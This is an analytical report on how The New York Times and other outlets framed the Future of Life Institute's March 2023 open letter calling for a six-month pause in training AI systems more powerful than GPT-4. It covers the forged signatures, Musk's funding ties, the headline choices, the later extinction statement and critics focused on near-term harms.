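# How The New York Times reported the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development

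## The letter and how it reached the press

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in March 2023, urged AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. FLI is a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, especially AI. The signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. News organisations around the world, including The New York Times, reported the letter on 29 March. No laboratory paused, but people still argue about the letter and how journalists covered it. Journalists had to decide what to put first, whom to name and which problem to present as the one at stake, choices that media researchers call framing. Those choices depended a good deal on what FLI had written and how the letter reached them.

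### The demands

OpenAI had launched GPT-4 on 14 March, two weeks before the news broke. It was the company's newest large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text. In the letter, FLI called for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4. It said the pause should be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. Other AI research and the use of systems already on the market could continue.

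The letter does not define "more powerful". The Future of Life Institute (FLI) later offered a rough definition in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It proposed using the total computation in a training run as a proxy for power, so that a pause could apply to every run above some threshold, but it did not specify the threshold.

FLI presented the dangers as questions, asking whether people should let machines flood their information channels with propaganda and untruth, and whether they should automate away all jobs, even the fulfilling ones. It also asked whether people should build nonhuman minds that might one day outnumber and replace them, and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation. It wrote that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

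Propaganda is a near-term harm that AI systems in use in 2023 could already cause, while replacement and loss of control fall under existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or permanently escapes human control. The twelve works that FLI cited for its opening claim about "profound risks" cover the same range. They include a well-known critique of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors, and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that far exceed human intelligence. A reporter could therefore have opened with disinformation, unemployment or the end of human control and still quoted the letter accurately.

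During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts were to write a shared set of safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Any system that followed the protocols had to be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof in a criminal trial. In a footnote, FLI claims ample legal precedent for this standard, but its example is a looser one from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, under which AI systems must not pose an "unreasonable safety risk".

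Governments had a longer list of work to do. FLI wanted:

- new regulators dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarks and similar tools to tell real material from synthetic
- a system of audits and certification
- legal liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research
- institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption, "especially to democracy"

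FLI justified the timing by citing OpenAI's recent statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems. "We agree," FLI wrote. "That point is now." FLI also argued that societies can hold a technology back, giving as examples human cloning and gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them.

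### FLI and Elon Musk

Five people founded FLI in 2014, including Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who was its president at the time of the letter, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. FLI says its staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused nonprofits. It says the other signatories learned of the letter only when FLI asked them to sign. Tegmark told Reuters, for its article *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that Musk had no role in drafting it.

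Musk's connection with the institute long predated the letter. He gave FLI $10 million in 2015, according to Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess*. In March 2022, Wikipedia's entry *Future of Life Institute* listed him on FLI's 14-person Scientific Advisory Board. On the day the news broke, Hendrix (2023), in *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems*, described FLI as "funded and advised by Elon Musk".

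How much of FLI's money came from Musk is less clear, and Reuters corrected its reporting on this. *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing ‘risks to society’* (Narayan, Hu and colleagues), its first-day report, described the Musk Foundation as FLI's primary funder, citing the European Union's register of lobbyists. A Reuters story of 31 March by Coulter (2023) later carried a correction saying that the foundation was "a major, not the primary" donor. The correction was in place by 5 April, when a website updated its syndicated copy of the story.

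The Musk Foundation gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) €3,531,696, or roughly $4.2 million, in 2021, which made it the largest listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The programmer Vitalik Buterin made a gift the same year that was so large it now serves partly as an endowment, and FLI's *Finances* page calls him "our largest donor by far". The endowment stood at about $665 million in 2021, and Musk's contribution that year equals about 0.6 per cent of that. The list of donors presumably left out Buterin's gift.

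FLI also states that donors do not influence its positions, except for Tallinn, who sits on its board. Musk had a possible motive of his own, since he had co-founded OpenAI and left it on poor terms in 2018. Tegmark called the idea that Musk was trying to slow a competitor "quite hilarious". Musk funded and advised FLI, but there is no evidence that he shaped the letter. Still, his name on it introduced a conflict of interest that a careful reporter would have wanted to explain.

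### The embargo and the false names

The letter is dated 22 March, and FLI has marked its anniversaries on that day, but it became public about a week later. Vice reported that it was published on Tuesday 28 March and that Bengio and Tegmark spoke at a press conference the next day. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *FLI open letter*, posted a link to it on a web forum at 04:04 on 29 March. If the time stamp, which gives no zone, is in universal time, the post went up at 00:04 in New York, which would fit a release set for midnight. Kahn (2023) had a report up at Fortune by 6:34 that morning, Eastern time. The 22 March date is most likely when FLI finished the text or began collecting signatures, since FLI distinguishes between when the letter was first circulated and when it was ready "to publish widely".

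Before its release, the letter was under embargo, an agreement that lets reporters see material early if they publish nothing until a set hour. Reporters get time to call people and check facts, and the source gets many stories at once. An embargo works only if nobody outside the agreement posts the material early. FLI says that somebody shared the letter on social media too soon, and that some people's names were then "incorrectly and maliciously added" to the list of signatories.

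Gorrell reports in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that before the embargo lifted, Bill Gates and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, appeared at the top of the list of signatories. When Gorrell emailed FLI about them, Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder and officer of the institute, replied that both signatures were fake and that FLI had removed them and "tightened our vetting process". After the embargo ended, Altman's name reappeared, and the rapper Ja Rule was listed near the top. Vice found that impostors had also signed as China's president, Xi Jinping, and as Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. Hendrix, writing on 29 March, could still see an entry for John Wick, the hitman played by Keanu Reeves, with "massage therapist" as his occupation.

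The early leak accounts for only some of the false names, since others kept appearing after the official release. This suggests that the sign-up form published names before anyone had checked them. FLI then stopped displaying new signatures while its checks caught up, and posted a notice that it had directly verified the names near the top.

The false signatures mattered to reporters because the letter was news mainly for who had signed it. People had warned about AI for years, but now well-known scientists and executives were asking for a halt. Altman's name would have made the story far bigger, because the head of OpenAI would have appeared to be calling on his own company to stop. Anyone who copied his name from the early list would have published a false claim about the story's central figure. The fakes also cast doubt on the real names. People working in AI told Gorrell that the list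 was "basically impossible to vet" and that they "didn't trust any of it".

To verify signatures, reporters had to ask the signatories one at a time. Krystal Hu of Reuters confirmed that Musk and Emad Mostaque, the head of the image-generation company Stability AI, had signed. Tegmark vouched for Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, which is a weaker check, since his own organisation was running the list. An FLI spokesperson told Reuters that Altman had not signed. Reporters on deadline can't check a thousand names, so they check a handful, starting with the famous ones. The Reuters and Fortune reports both open with Musk. His celebrity would probably have put him there anyway, but the unreliable list gave reporters another reason to stick to names they could confirm.

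### How many people signed

On 29 March, Reuters and Hendrix both reported more than 1,000 signatures, and Kahn reported more than 1,100. By 31 March, Reuters was reporting more than 1,800. But *Pause Giant AI Experiments!* (Akhil, 2023), an FLI newsletter also dated 31 March, puts the number at "over 30,000".

Both numbers can be right. FLI had stopped displaying new names but was still collecting them, so Reuters was probably counting the visible, vetted list while FLI counted everyone who had filled in the form. Vice also reported more than 30,000 signers, in an article that seems to be from the same week because it says the letter was released on "Tuesday". The exact day is uncertain because the dates on FLI's newsletter pages are imprecise. *Don't Look Up!* (Jones, 2023), another issue of the newsletter, is also dated 31 March but describes events from April.

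After that the total hardly moved. FLI reported more than 30,000 signatures in September 2023 and again in March 2024, and the letter's page showed 31,810 in August 2026. Nearly everyone who signed seems to have done so within days of the first headlines. The apparent jump from about 1,000 to more than 30,000 therefore reflects both a real rush of signers and a backlog of names waiting to be checked.

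### What FLI said the letter achieved

FLI began describing the letter's success almost at once. On its FAQ page, it cited "intense media coverage" and listed two events from the same week. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, had asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, and the UN agency UNESCO had called on governments to enact a global ethical framework for AI. Akhil told subscribers that the Financial Times, Wired, The New York Times "and a dozen others" had covered the letter extensively. Jones, under the heading "AI safety goes mainstream", added Fox, Time, NBC, Vox and The Economist.

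Jones also reported political effects. Twelve members of the European Parliament, "spurred on" by the letter, had called for tailored rules for large general-purpose models and for a global summit. The leaders of three international standards bodies had cited the letter, and a US Senate subcommittee had discussed it with expert witnesses. The Future of Life Institute's *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later* credited the letter with "kickstarting the conversation around existential risks from AI".

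FLI had an obvious interest in presenting the letter as influential. It wrote the letter, was asking newsletter readers to sign it, and gains standing with donors and officials when its campaigns look effective. Media and outreach also accounted for 11 per cent of its $17 million spending in 2024. That doesn't make its claims false, and anyone can check whether legislators or standards bodies cited the letter, as FLI says. Influence is much harder to establish, and the bolder claims are weakened by the fact that governments were already working on AI policy before the letter appeared. Hendrix noted on 29 March that the European Union already expected to finish its AI Act that year, that the British government had published its own AI policy paper the same day, and that an American federal agency had issued a framework for managing AI risk in January.

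FLI's leaders differ in how much influence they claim for the letter. Aguirre's anniversary essay, *The Pause Letter* (2024), lists President Biden's executive order on AI, the declaration that 28 countries signed at a British summit, and the AI Act as events of the same twelve months, but does not say that the letter caused them. Tegmark was less careful in an interview with Albergotti (2023), *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*. Asked what effect the letter had had, he said that it "exploded into the public sphere" and immediately went on to mention Senate hearings.

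In the same interview, Tegmark said he had never expected an immediate pause and that his "key goal" had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down. Fortune (2023) reported in June that Musk also said he had not thought anyone would agree to the pause. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had already said in March that the letter's backers probably meant it as "a conversation starter". On its FAQ page, however, FLI called it "the central hope" that the companies would pause and coordinate. Perhaps FLI wanted a pause but would settle for a debate. If the aim was publicity, the letter succeeded, as FLI's long lists of newspapers show, but it failed to bring about the pause demanded in its first sentence.

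FLI acknowledged in September 2023 that "a pause never materialized" and said the race between companies had if anything intensified. Aguirre said much the same six months later. Altman had said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he gave no sign that the letter was the reason. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

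## What the Times published, as others recorded it

The New York Times published its news report, by Cade Metz and Gregory Schmidt, on 29 March 2023 under a headline that began *Elon Musk and Others Call for Pause on A.I.* and went on to cite "profound risks to society". The rest of this section relies on people who quoted or described the article, not on the article itself.

### The report of 29 March

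Casey Newton, who co-hosts the Times podcast Hard Fork, quoted the first three paragraphs of Metz and Schmidt's article a day later in *The AI industry really should slow down a little*, a piece in his technology newsletter, Platformer. Metz and Schmidt began by reporting that "more than 1,000 technology leaders and researchers, including Elon Musk" had urged laboratories to pause development of the most advanced systems, and had warned of "profound risks to society and humanity".

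The second paragraph is mostly a quotation in which FLI describes an "out-of-control race" to build digital minds that not even their creators can understand or control. In the third, Metz and Schmidt name three more signatories: Wozniak; Andrew Yang, a 2020 presidential candidate; and Rachel Bronson, who headed the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The Bulletin sets the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of how close humanity is to destroying itself.

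Musk came first in the headline, but the story's first sentence began with the group, including researchers, and then mentioned him as an example. Newspaper editors often write the headlines for their reporters' stories, which may explain the difference.

The article's opening gave more weight to the larger dangers. FLI's questions to the reader had started with propaganda and jobs, but Metz and Schmidt used the passage about losing control in their second paragraph and mentioned the Doomsday Clock in their third. Newton also read the letter as being about the larger dangers, calling it "a milestone in the march of existential AI dread toward mainstream awareness". However, "profound risks" could also cover a flood of fake news, not only human extinction.

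The Times also spoke to Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had signed the letter. In *The Open Letter Controversy*, Marcus wrote that he had told the paper of "a perfect storm of corporate irresponsibility", fast adoption, missing regulation and many unknowns. His post records what he told the reporters, which may not match what they printed, but it shows that they heard from a signatory worried mostly about existing technology. Marcus doubted that language models were close to human-level intelligence, but he feared them because they were unreliable and companies were releasing them everywhere at once.

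Complex's *Elon Musk Among 1,000 Tech Leaders Who Signed Open Letter*, published on 30 March 2023, credited the Times and named the same three people after Musk as the Times had. It added that Altman had not signed. It also shortened the phrase "technology leaders and researchers" in the Times's first sentence to "technology leaders".

### Musk first

Boing Boing (2023), a blog about technology and culture, objected to the Times headline on the day it appeared. Its writer quoted the first half and complained that the paper still treated Musk as "the preeminent public intellectual in tech". Marcus also thought Musk was getting more attention than he deserved.

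But several other outlets also named Musk in their headlines. Narayan and colleagues at Reuters had a headline almost identical to the Times's, beginning with "Elon Musk and others" and ending with "risks to society". CNN ran Kelly's *Elon Musk and other tech leaders call for pause* (2023), and Fortune added Wozniak in Kahn's *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (2023). Axios, too, used "others" in *Key lines from Elon Musk, others' call to pause AI development*. The Associated Press (AP) mentioned scientists alongside Musk in O'Brien's *Musk, scientists call for halt to AI race sparked by ChatGPT* (2023).

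Two outlets left Elon Musk out of their headlines. Hendrix's headline at Tech Policy Press referred to "AI Researchers, Executives", and the German broadcaster DW's was *Tech experts call for 6-month pause on AI development* (2023).

Musk is the first or only person named in six of the eight headlines, and only two mention scientists or researchers. Eight hand-picked headlines can't show how the press as a whole behaved, especially as websites often rewrite headlines during the day. The resemblance between the Times and Reuters headlines doesn't show that either copied the other, since both had the same letter and the same celebrity to work with. But the comparison does show that putting Musk first was an ordinary choice, so any criticism of the Times for it applies to most of its competitors too.

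Putting Musk first was still a choice. Hendrix listed Bengio, Marcus and Russell before Musk. The AP's text, if not the headline, likewise put "prominent computer scientists" ahead of Musk and Wozniak when GBH, a Boston public broadcaster, carried it. Kahn, however, named six executives and entrepreneurs before Bengio. The AP also reported that some signatories were not worried about superhuman AI, and gave as an example Marcus, who feared "mediocre AI" in the hands of criminals.

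Naming famous signatories was risky that day because many of the signatures were fake. Kelly had to correct an early version of the CNN story, which said that Gates and Altman had signed.

The Times and Reuters headlines also both shortened FLI's phrase "to society and humanity" to just society, probably to save space. A risk to humanity sounds more like extinction than a risk to society does, which could be disinformation or unemployment. The Times headline named a celebrity first, but it did not play up existential risk.

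"Pause on A.I." describes the letter too loosely. FLI had asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and Axios quoted its statement that this did not mean "a pause on AI development in general". Metz and Schmidt were more accurate in their first sentence, where they wrote "the most advanced systems". Of the eight headlines, Hendrix's was the most accurate because it specified training.

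### Sundar Pichai on Hard Fork

On Friday 31 March, Newton and his co-host Kevin Roose, a Times technology columnist, asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about the letter. The New York Times' notes for the episode, *Google C.E.O. Sundar Pichai on Bard*, link to the letter story without mentioning Musk. They describe the signatories as "technology leaders and researchers", as the article's first sentence does.

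Newton had already sided with the letter in Platformer the day before. He wrote that he applied "a pretty steep discount" to anything Musk said but found the collective argument persuasive. He thought six months without larger models was a minor request that would give people time to see how GPT-4 and its rivals affected the world. He had concluded from years of covering social media that speed makes harm more likely.

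Roose asked Pichai what he thought of the letter and of slowing down for six months. Pichai said the concerns had merit and the spirit of the letter was worth having in public, even if he might disagree with the details. He recalled talking to Musk eight years earlier, when Musk was already deeply worried about AI safety. Pichai treated Musk's concern as genuine and long-standing, though he ran a competing company himself and many people suspected Musk of trying to hold back a competitor.

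Pichai also cited a precedent from the 1970s, when leading geneticists met at Asilomar in California to work out voluntary rules for research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. He thought AI could use something similar, along with regulation.

Roose then asked whether Google would consider pausing. Pichai said it was not clear to him how anyone would do it, according to *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023) in Fortune. When Roose suggested an email telling Google's engineers to take a six-month break, Pichai replied, "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" Roose called this a collective action problem, because everyone might be better off if all the companies stopped, but a company that stopped alone would fall behind. Pichai saw "no way to do this effectively without getting governments involved".

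This is closer to the letter than it sounds, because FLI had asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not agree on one. But Pichai did not ask for a moratorium. He wanted AI to be regulated well, which commits Google to very little. If coordination was the only obstacle, he could have promised to stop as soon as his rivals did, but Mollman reports no such offer.

Commercial interest doesn't explain his answer very well either. Google was trying to catch up with OpenAI at the time, and under FLI's terms it could have kept training systems up to GPT-4's level while OpenAI waited.

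Roose also asked how likely it was that a more advanced AI would destroy humanity. Pichai gave no number, but said there was "a spectrum of possibilities" that included destruction. He said language models might stop improving after two more generations, though he doubted it, or they might improve a great deal in two years. He took some hope from comparing AI to climate change, because nobody can get safety alone, so everyone eventually has a reason to cooperate. Roose objected that Pichai seemed to want people to worry and then to take comfort from their worrying. Pichai answered that people would get something like this wrong by not worrying about it.

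Within two days of a headline about risks to society, one of the most powerful people in the industry was asked about human extinction on a Times podcast.

### Musk's own plans, and Geoffrey Hinton

In April the Times reported on Musk's own work in AI, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk ramps up AI efforts as he warns of pitfalls*. Three people told the paper that he had hired top researchers from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to work at Twitter, which he owned. Two people said that OpenAI had been paying Twitter about $2 million a year for data to help build ChatGPT, and that Musk cut off OpenAI's access because he thought the price was too low.

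Fox Business added that Musk had started a company called X.AI, according to a Nevada filing dated 9 March, nearly two weeks before the date on the pause letter. Musk had warned about AI for years, so he may well have meant what he signed. But the Times's reporting helped readers see that he was also preparing to compete with the companies he was asking to pause.

On 1 May the Times published its next big story, Metz's interview with Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google after about a decade. Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Bengio and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, the mathematical models behind systems such as ChatGPT. He said part of him now regretted his life's work.

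*‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) connected Hinton's interview with the pause letter. According to AppleInsider, Hinton had not signed the letter because he did not want to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit. His position was, if anything, stricter than FLI's. He thought companies should not scale the technology up further "until they have understood whether they can control it", a condition with no six-month limit.

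Hinton's fears ranged from the immediate to the remote, and journalists who retold the interview could choose which to emphasize. Prakash gave most space to fake images and text, "bad actors" and lost jobs. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* focused more on the race between companies and on Hinton's change of mind about machines smarter than people, which he no longer thought were 30 to 50 years away or more. Both accounts are accurate, but they give different impressions of what worried him.

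Hinton also objected, writing on Twitter that Metz had implied he left Google to criticise it. He said he had left so that he could talk about AI's dangers without having to consider the effect on the company, and that Google had "acted very responsibly". He soon added that he had perhaps overreacted and was only "correcting a nuance".

DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* says Hinton told the Times that AI posed "profound risks to society and humanity". That phrase, the best known in the letter, is FLI's. Hinton, who had declined to sign the letter, may have repeated it, but more likely someone at DW mistook a quotation from the letter for Hinton's words.

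### The extinction statement

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a 22-word statement calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be treated as a global priority like pandemics and nuclear war. It initially had more than 350 signatories. Roose (2023) covered it for the Times the same day in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. According to IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they’re ushering in ‘risk of extinction’* (2023), the Times noted that Hinton and Bengio had signed and that Meta's LeCun had not.

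Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the Times that the statement was so short because he had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", which "dilutes the message", according to *Q&A* (2023), an interview in the Columbia Journalism Review. He also described the statement as a "coming out" for some people in the industry. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* repeated his remark that even AI researchers wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", when many of their colleagues privately had the same worries.

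The Center for AI Safety and the Times presented the signatories differently. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) begins its headline with "Top AI Scientists Warn" and names Hinton and Bengio first. The Times attributed the warning to "Industry Leaders". It had good reason to prefer them, because scientists had been warning about AI for some time and it was more unusual to hear it from the people selling the product. An analyst at the research firm Gartner, quoted by IT Brew, called the statement "without precedent" for that reason.

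In two months, the Times's headlines went from Musk and "profound risks to society", to Hinton and "danger ahead", to industry leaders and the "risk of extinction". The change probably reflects what the paper's sources were saying more than growing alarm at the Times. The Center for AI Safety had written only about extinction, and the Times put "Risk of Extinction" in quotation marks.

The two texts also had different signatories. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, noted that several leading figures who had not signed the pause letter had signed the new one, while Musk and Wozniak were missing. The list of signatories to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* shows how much the groups overlapped.

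| Person | Pause letter | Statement on AI Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Yes | Yes |
| Stuart Russell | Yes | Yes |
| Emad Mostaque, Stability AI | Yes | Yes |
| Connor Leahy, Conjecture | Yes | Yes |
| Elon Musk | Yes | No |
| Steve Wozniak | Yes | No |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | No | Yes |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | No | Yes |
| Kevin Scott, Microsoft | No | Yes |
| Geoffrey Hinton | No | Yes |
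| Yann LeCun, Meta | No | No |

Tegmark, Tallinn and Aguirre of FLI also signed the statement, so some of the same people backed both the pause and the warning about extinction. Unlike the pause letter, the statement was also signed by the heads of the companies that FLI had asked to stop. Altman had complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The statement has no nuance at all, as Meyer remarked, but it doesn't call for a pause either, and he suspected that this lack of detail attracted the executives. They could agree that their technology was enormously powerful without promising to do anything differently.

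The center had also checked the names on its list by email or through personal contact. Altman and Gates, whose signatures on the pause letter were forged, are both on it.

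## What signers and critics objected to

### The attention to Musk

The day after he spoke to the Times, Gary Marcus posted a long list of things he thought people had got wrong about the letter. Marcus, who had signed and promoted it, said the pushback had come "from practically every front imaginable". Some of it concerned Musk and his motives. Marcus thought critics were attacking the letter's sponsor, FLI, and ignoring the signers, most of whom had no connection to it. He wrote that the "real news" was the agreement of "so many people who are not natural allies", such as himself and Bengio, who had clashed in a well-known 2019 debate over the best way forward for AI.

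Marcus has a point about his alliance with Bengio. When two people who usually disagree sign the same text, neither is likely to be deferring to the other, so readers learn more from their agreement than from a celebrity's signature. But Marcus was complaining mainly about attacks on the letter, not about news stories, and the story he proposed was about himself. He also wanted people to judge the letter "by what it says, not who wrote it", and by that standard neither his alliance with Bengio nor Musk's money should matter.

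Reporters had ordinary reasons for leading with Musk. Nearly every reader of a general newspaper knew who he was, while few knew of Bengio or Marcus. His signature was also one of the few that reporters had confirmed, and his ties to OpenAI and FLI were newsworthy in themselves.

Putting Musk first can lead readers to mistake his views for those of all the signers. Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate*, published on 30 March 2023, roughly equated the letter's argument with that of "longtermist" critics like Musk. Longtermists give great weight to the welfare of people in the distant future, so many of them worry most about extinction. Marcus insisted that many signatories, himself included, were worried at least as much about short-term risk. A reader commented on his post that his position had "gotten lost" through his association with FLI.

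Marcus also complained that people were describing the letter as a ban on AI, asking, "Did anybody even read the letter?" This is a fairer criticism of the Times's loosely worded headline than the complaint about Musk, though Marcus didn't aim it at the paper.

### Why people signed

For a course paper in spring 2023, MIT students Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec asked early signatories why they had signed the letter. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) points out that FLI had personally approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures before publication, yet the public had heard the opinions of only a few, such as Musk and Tegmark.

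They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public, and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails and got 37 contributions. They spoke to 21 of the contributors, and the others answered online forms.

"Almost none" of the signers had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any of them expected one. One anonymous signatory said that a large majority did not "envision the apocalyptic scenario" in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but signed anyway. Another signatory admitted they had not read the whole letter.

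Some interviewees feared human extinction. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, argued that if powerful AI had even a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity, nobody should build it. But most of the worries that Struckman and Kupiec recorded were more immediate, including convincing falsehoods, fraud, people's attachment to chatbots and the power of a few companies. Most interviewees mentioned lost jobs. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was angry about the low pay and lack of psychological support for content moderators in poorer countries.

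Few signatories expected a pause, but some hoped that the letter would give cautious companies an excuse to slow down, and others wanted to get the attention of regulators or the public. Perilli thought it was the only way to attract so much media coverage. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University signed partly because "the main signatories" gave it a chance of public impact, though Marcus thought the famous names were a distraction.

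The study is useful but weak evidence about the signatories as a whole. Only about a quarter of those contacted contributed, and the extra emails to MIT addresses skewed the sample towards that university. Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge an "exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias". They did not ask directly about extinction on either form, so "a large majority" is their summary of what people volunteered. They held most of the interviews in late April and early May, after a month of public criticism, when signatories might have wanted to distance themselves from the letter's more dramatic passages. The participants then approved how the paper represented them.

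Signing the letter did not necessarily mean agreeing with everything in it. The figure "more than 1,000" is a count of the people willing to be associated with the letter, and reporters could find out what those people feared only by asking them.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wrote *The Techlash*, a book about press coverage of big technology companies, thinks journalists should ask more about the organisers. Her Freethink article *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* argues that news outlets quote warnings of catastrophe without explaining the two movements behind them, rationalism and effective altruism. Rationalism began online and aims to improve reasoning. Effective altruists try to do the most good they can with their money and careers. Weiss-Blatt wants reporters to ask who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for their work.

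Her questions apply well to FLI. Tallinn, its co-founder, is one of the three donors she considers most responsible for the spread of organisations focused on existential risk from AI. She also says journalists should mention the cryptocurrency gift FLI received in 2021, which came from Buterin. Reporters who presented Musk as the letter's funder were right to ask about funding but named the wrong donor.

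But the source of a warning's funding doesn't show whether the warning is true, and Weiss-Blatt is not neutral. She calls the alarm of 2023 "mass hysteria" and drew the essay from a book she was about to publish. Her explanation also fits FLI better than it fits signers like Vardi and Winfield, who signed because of problems they could already see.

She is more persuasive on why alarming stories spread. Ryan Heath, formerly of Axios, told her it was no surprise that "the negative scenario gets more clicks". Her example from the Times is Roose's February 2023 article about a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Microsoft's chief technology officer called it one of the most-read stories in the paper's history. Because the article came out weeks before the letter, it shows what the Times's readers liked, not how the paper handled FLI's campaign.

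Around the time of the letter, Techdirt criticised the Times in *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, accusing "prestige news outlets" of tabloid scaremongering. It was objecting to an opinion essay by Harari and two co-authors, *If we don't master AI, it will master us*. The criticism therefore applied to the newspaper's choice of which outside opinions to print, not to its news reporting.

### Near-term harms

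The most forceful objections to the letter came from Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, whose critique of language models FLI had cited. On 31 March they published *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* in reply, through DAIR, a research institute Gebru founded. They wrote that the harms of AI are "real and present" and come from the people and companies that deploy it.

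Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell listed AI's active harms as exploited workers and "massive data theft", a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands, PC Gamer reported. They agreed with some of FLI's recommendations, such as watermarks, which they had proposed themselves, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

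FLI had not ignored those harms, as its question about propaganda shows. The critics' better argument was that six months without a successor to GPT-4 would have done nothing for a badly paid data labeller or someone rejected by a biased program, because existing systems would have stayed on sale. Gebru and her co-authors also rejected the idea that society's "only choice is how fast to run", and wanted people to decide what companies should build and for whose benefit.

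Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on society, said that FLI's focus on hypothetical risks distracted from "the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". Two months later, Meyer wrote in Fortune (2023) that this focus was one of the most heavily criticised elements of the letter. He doubted the extinction risk himself and added that a danger can be "societal" in scale without being existential.

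These critics had a stake too, but they also had expertise. Many had spent years studying bias, labour conditions or corporate power, and they could reasonably fear losing legislators' attention to people with more money and more dramatic predictions.

Most of them criticised FLI rather than the press. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work FLI had also cited, came closer to criticising the coverage when she told Reuters that risks short of extinction "don't receive the same kind of Hollywood-level attention". In an editorial later in 2023, Nature objected to "the doomsday talk dominating debates about AI". Its editors thought such talk encouraged an arms race between countries and let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

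The distraction charge depends on attention being limited, so that a story about extinction replaces one about bias. That is true of a front page on a given day, but less so over a week. Reuters, Fox Business and PC Gamer all ran stories about the reply to FLI, and PC Gamer, a games magazine, seems very unlikely to have covered Gebru's views on labour practices that week without the letter.

Marcus answered that people could worry about both kinds of risk. Huw Price, a philosopher and former director of two Cambridge centres that study AI and existential risk, developed this point at greater length in reply to Nature. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that good regulation has to deal with short-term and long-term risks together, and that choosing one would be "tying one hand behind our back". The two are also connected, since decisions about today's systems limit what people can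 do about later ones.

Price mainly argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He compares AI with commercial aviation, where he roughly estimates there is one serious accident in 10 million flights. He says a risk to the whole species should be no higher than that, so anyone who wants to dismiss it needs extremely good evidence. An obvious objection is that people could use this principle to block almost anything by imagining a big enough catastrophe. Price admits the problem but replies that many experts' estimates for AI are "very far from tiny".

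This is a good reason not to laugh at the risk, but it is less help to an editor deciding how much space to give extinction on a day when there is also a story about biased software. Price accepts that time and money are limited and recommends that people who study the two kinds of risk work together. He was criticizing Nature and a Washington Post article, not the Times.

Some people concerned with present harms also accepted that future risks needed attention. Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser, had shared a statement on AI harms that Gebru also signed. VentureBeat reported that Nelson then cited a working group's view that present-day harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" both needed urgent attention. The disagreement was therefore partly about how much attention each should get.

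Others thought a pause was a bad idea. Andrew Ng, a prominent computer scientist, said in a tweet that Axios quoted that only governments could enforce one, and that their doing so would be "awful innovation policy". Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, whose parent organisation takes industry funding, warned that China would gain an advantage.

### The argument returns in 2026

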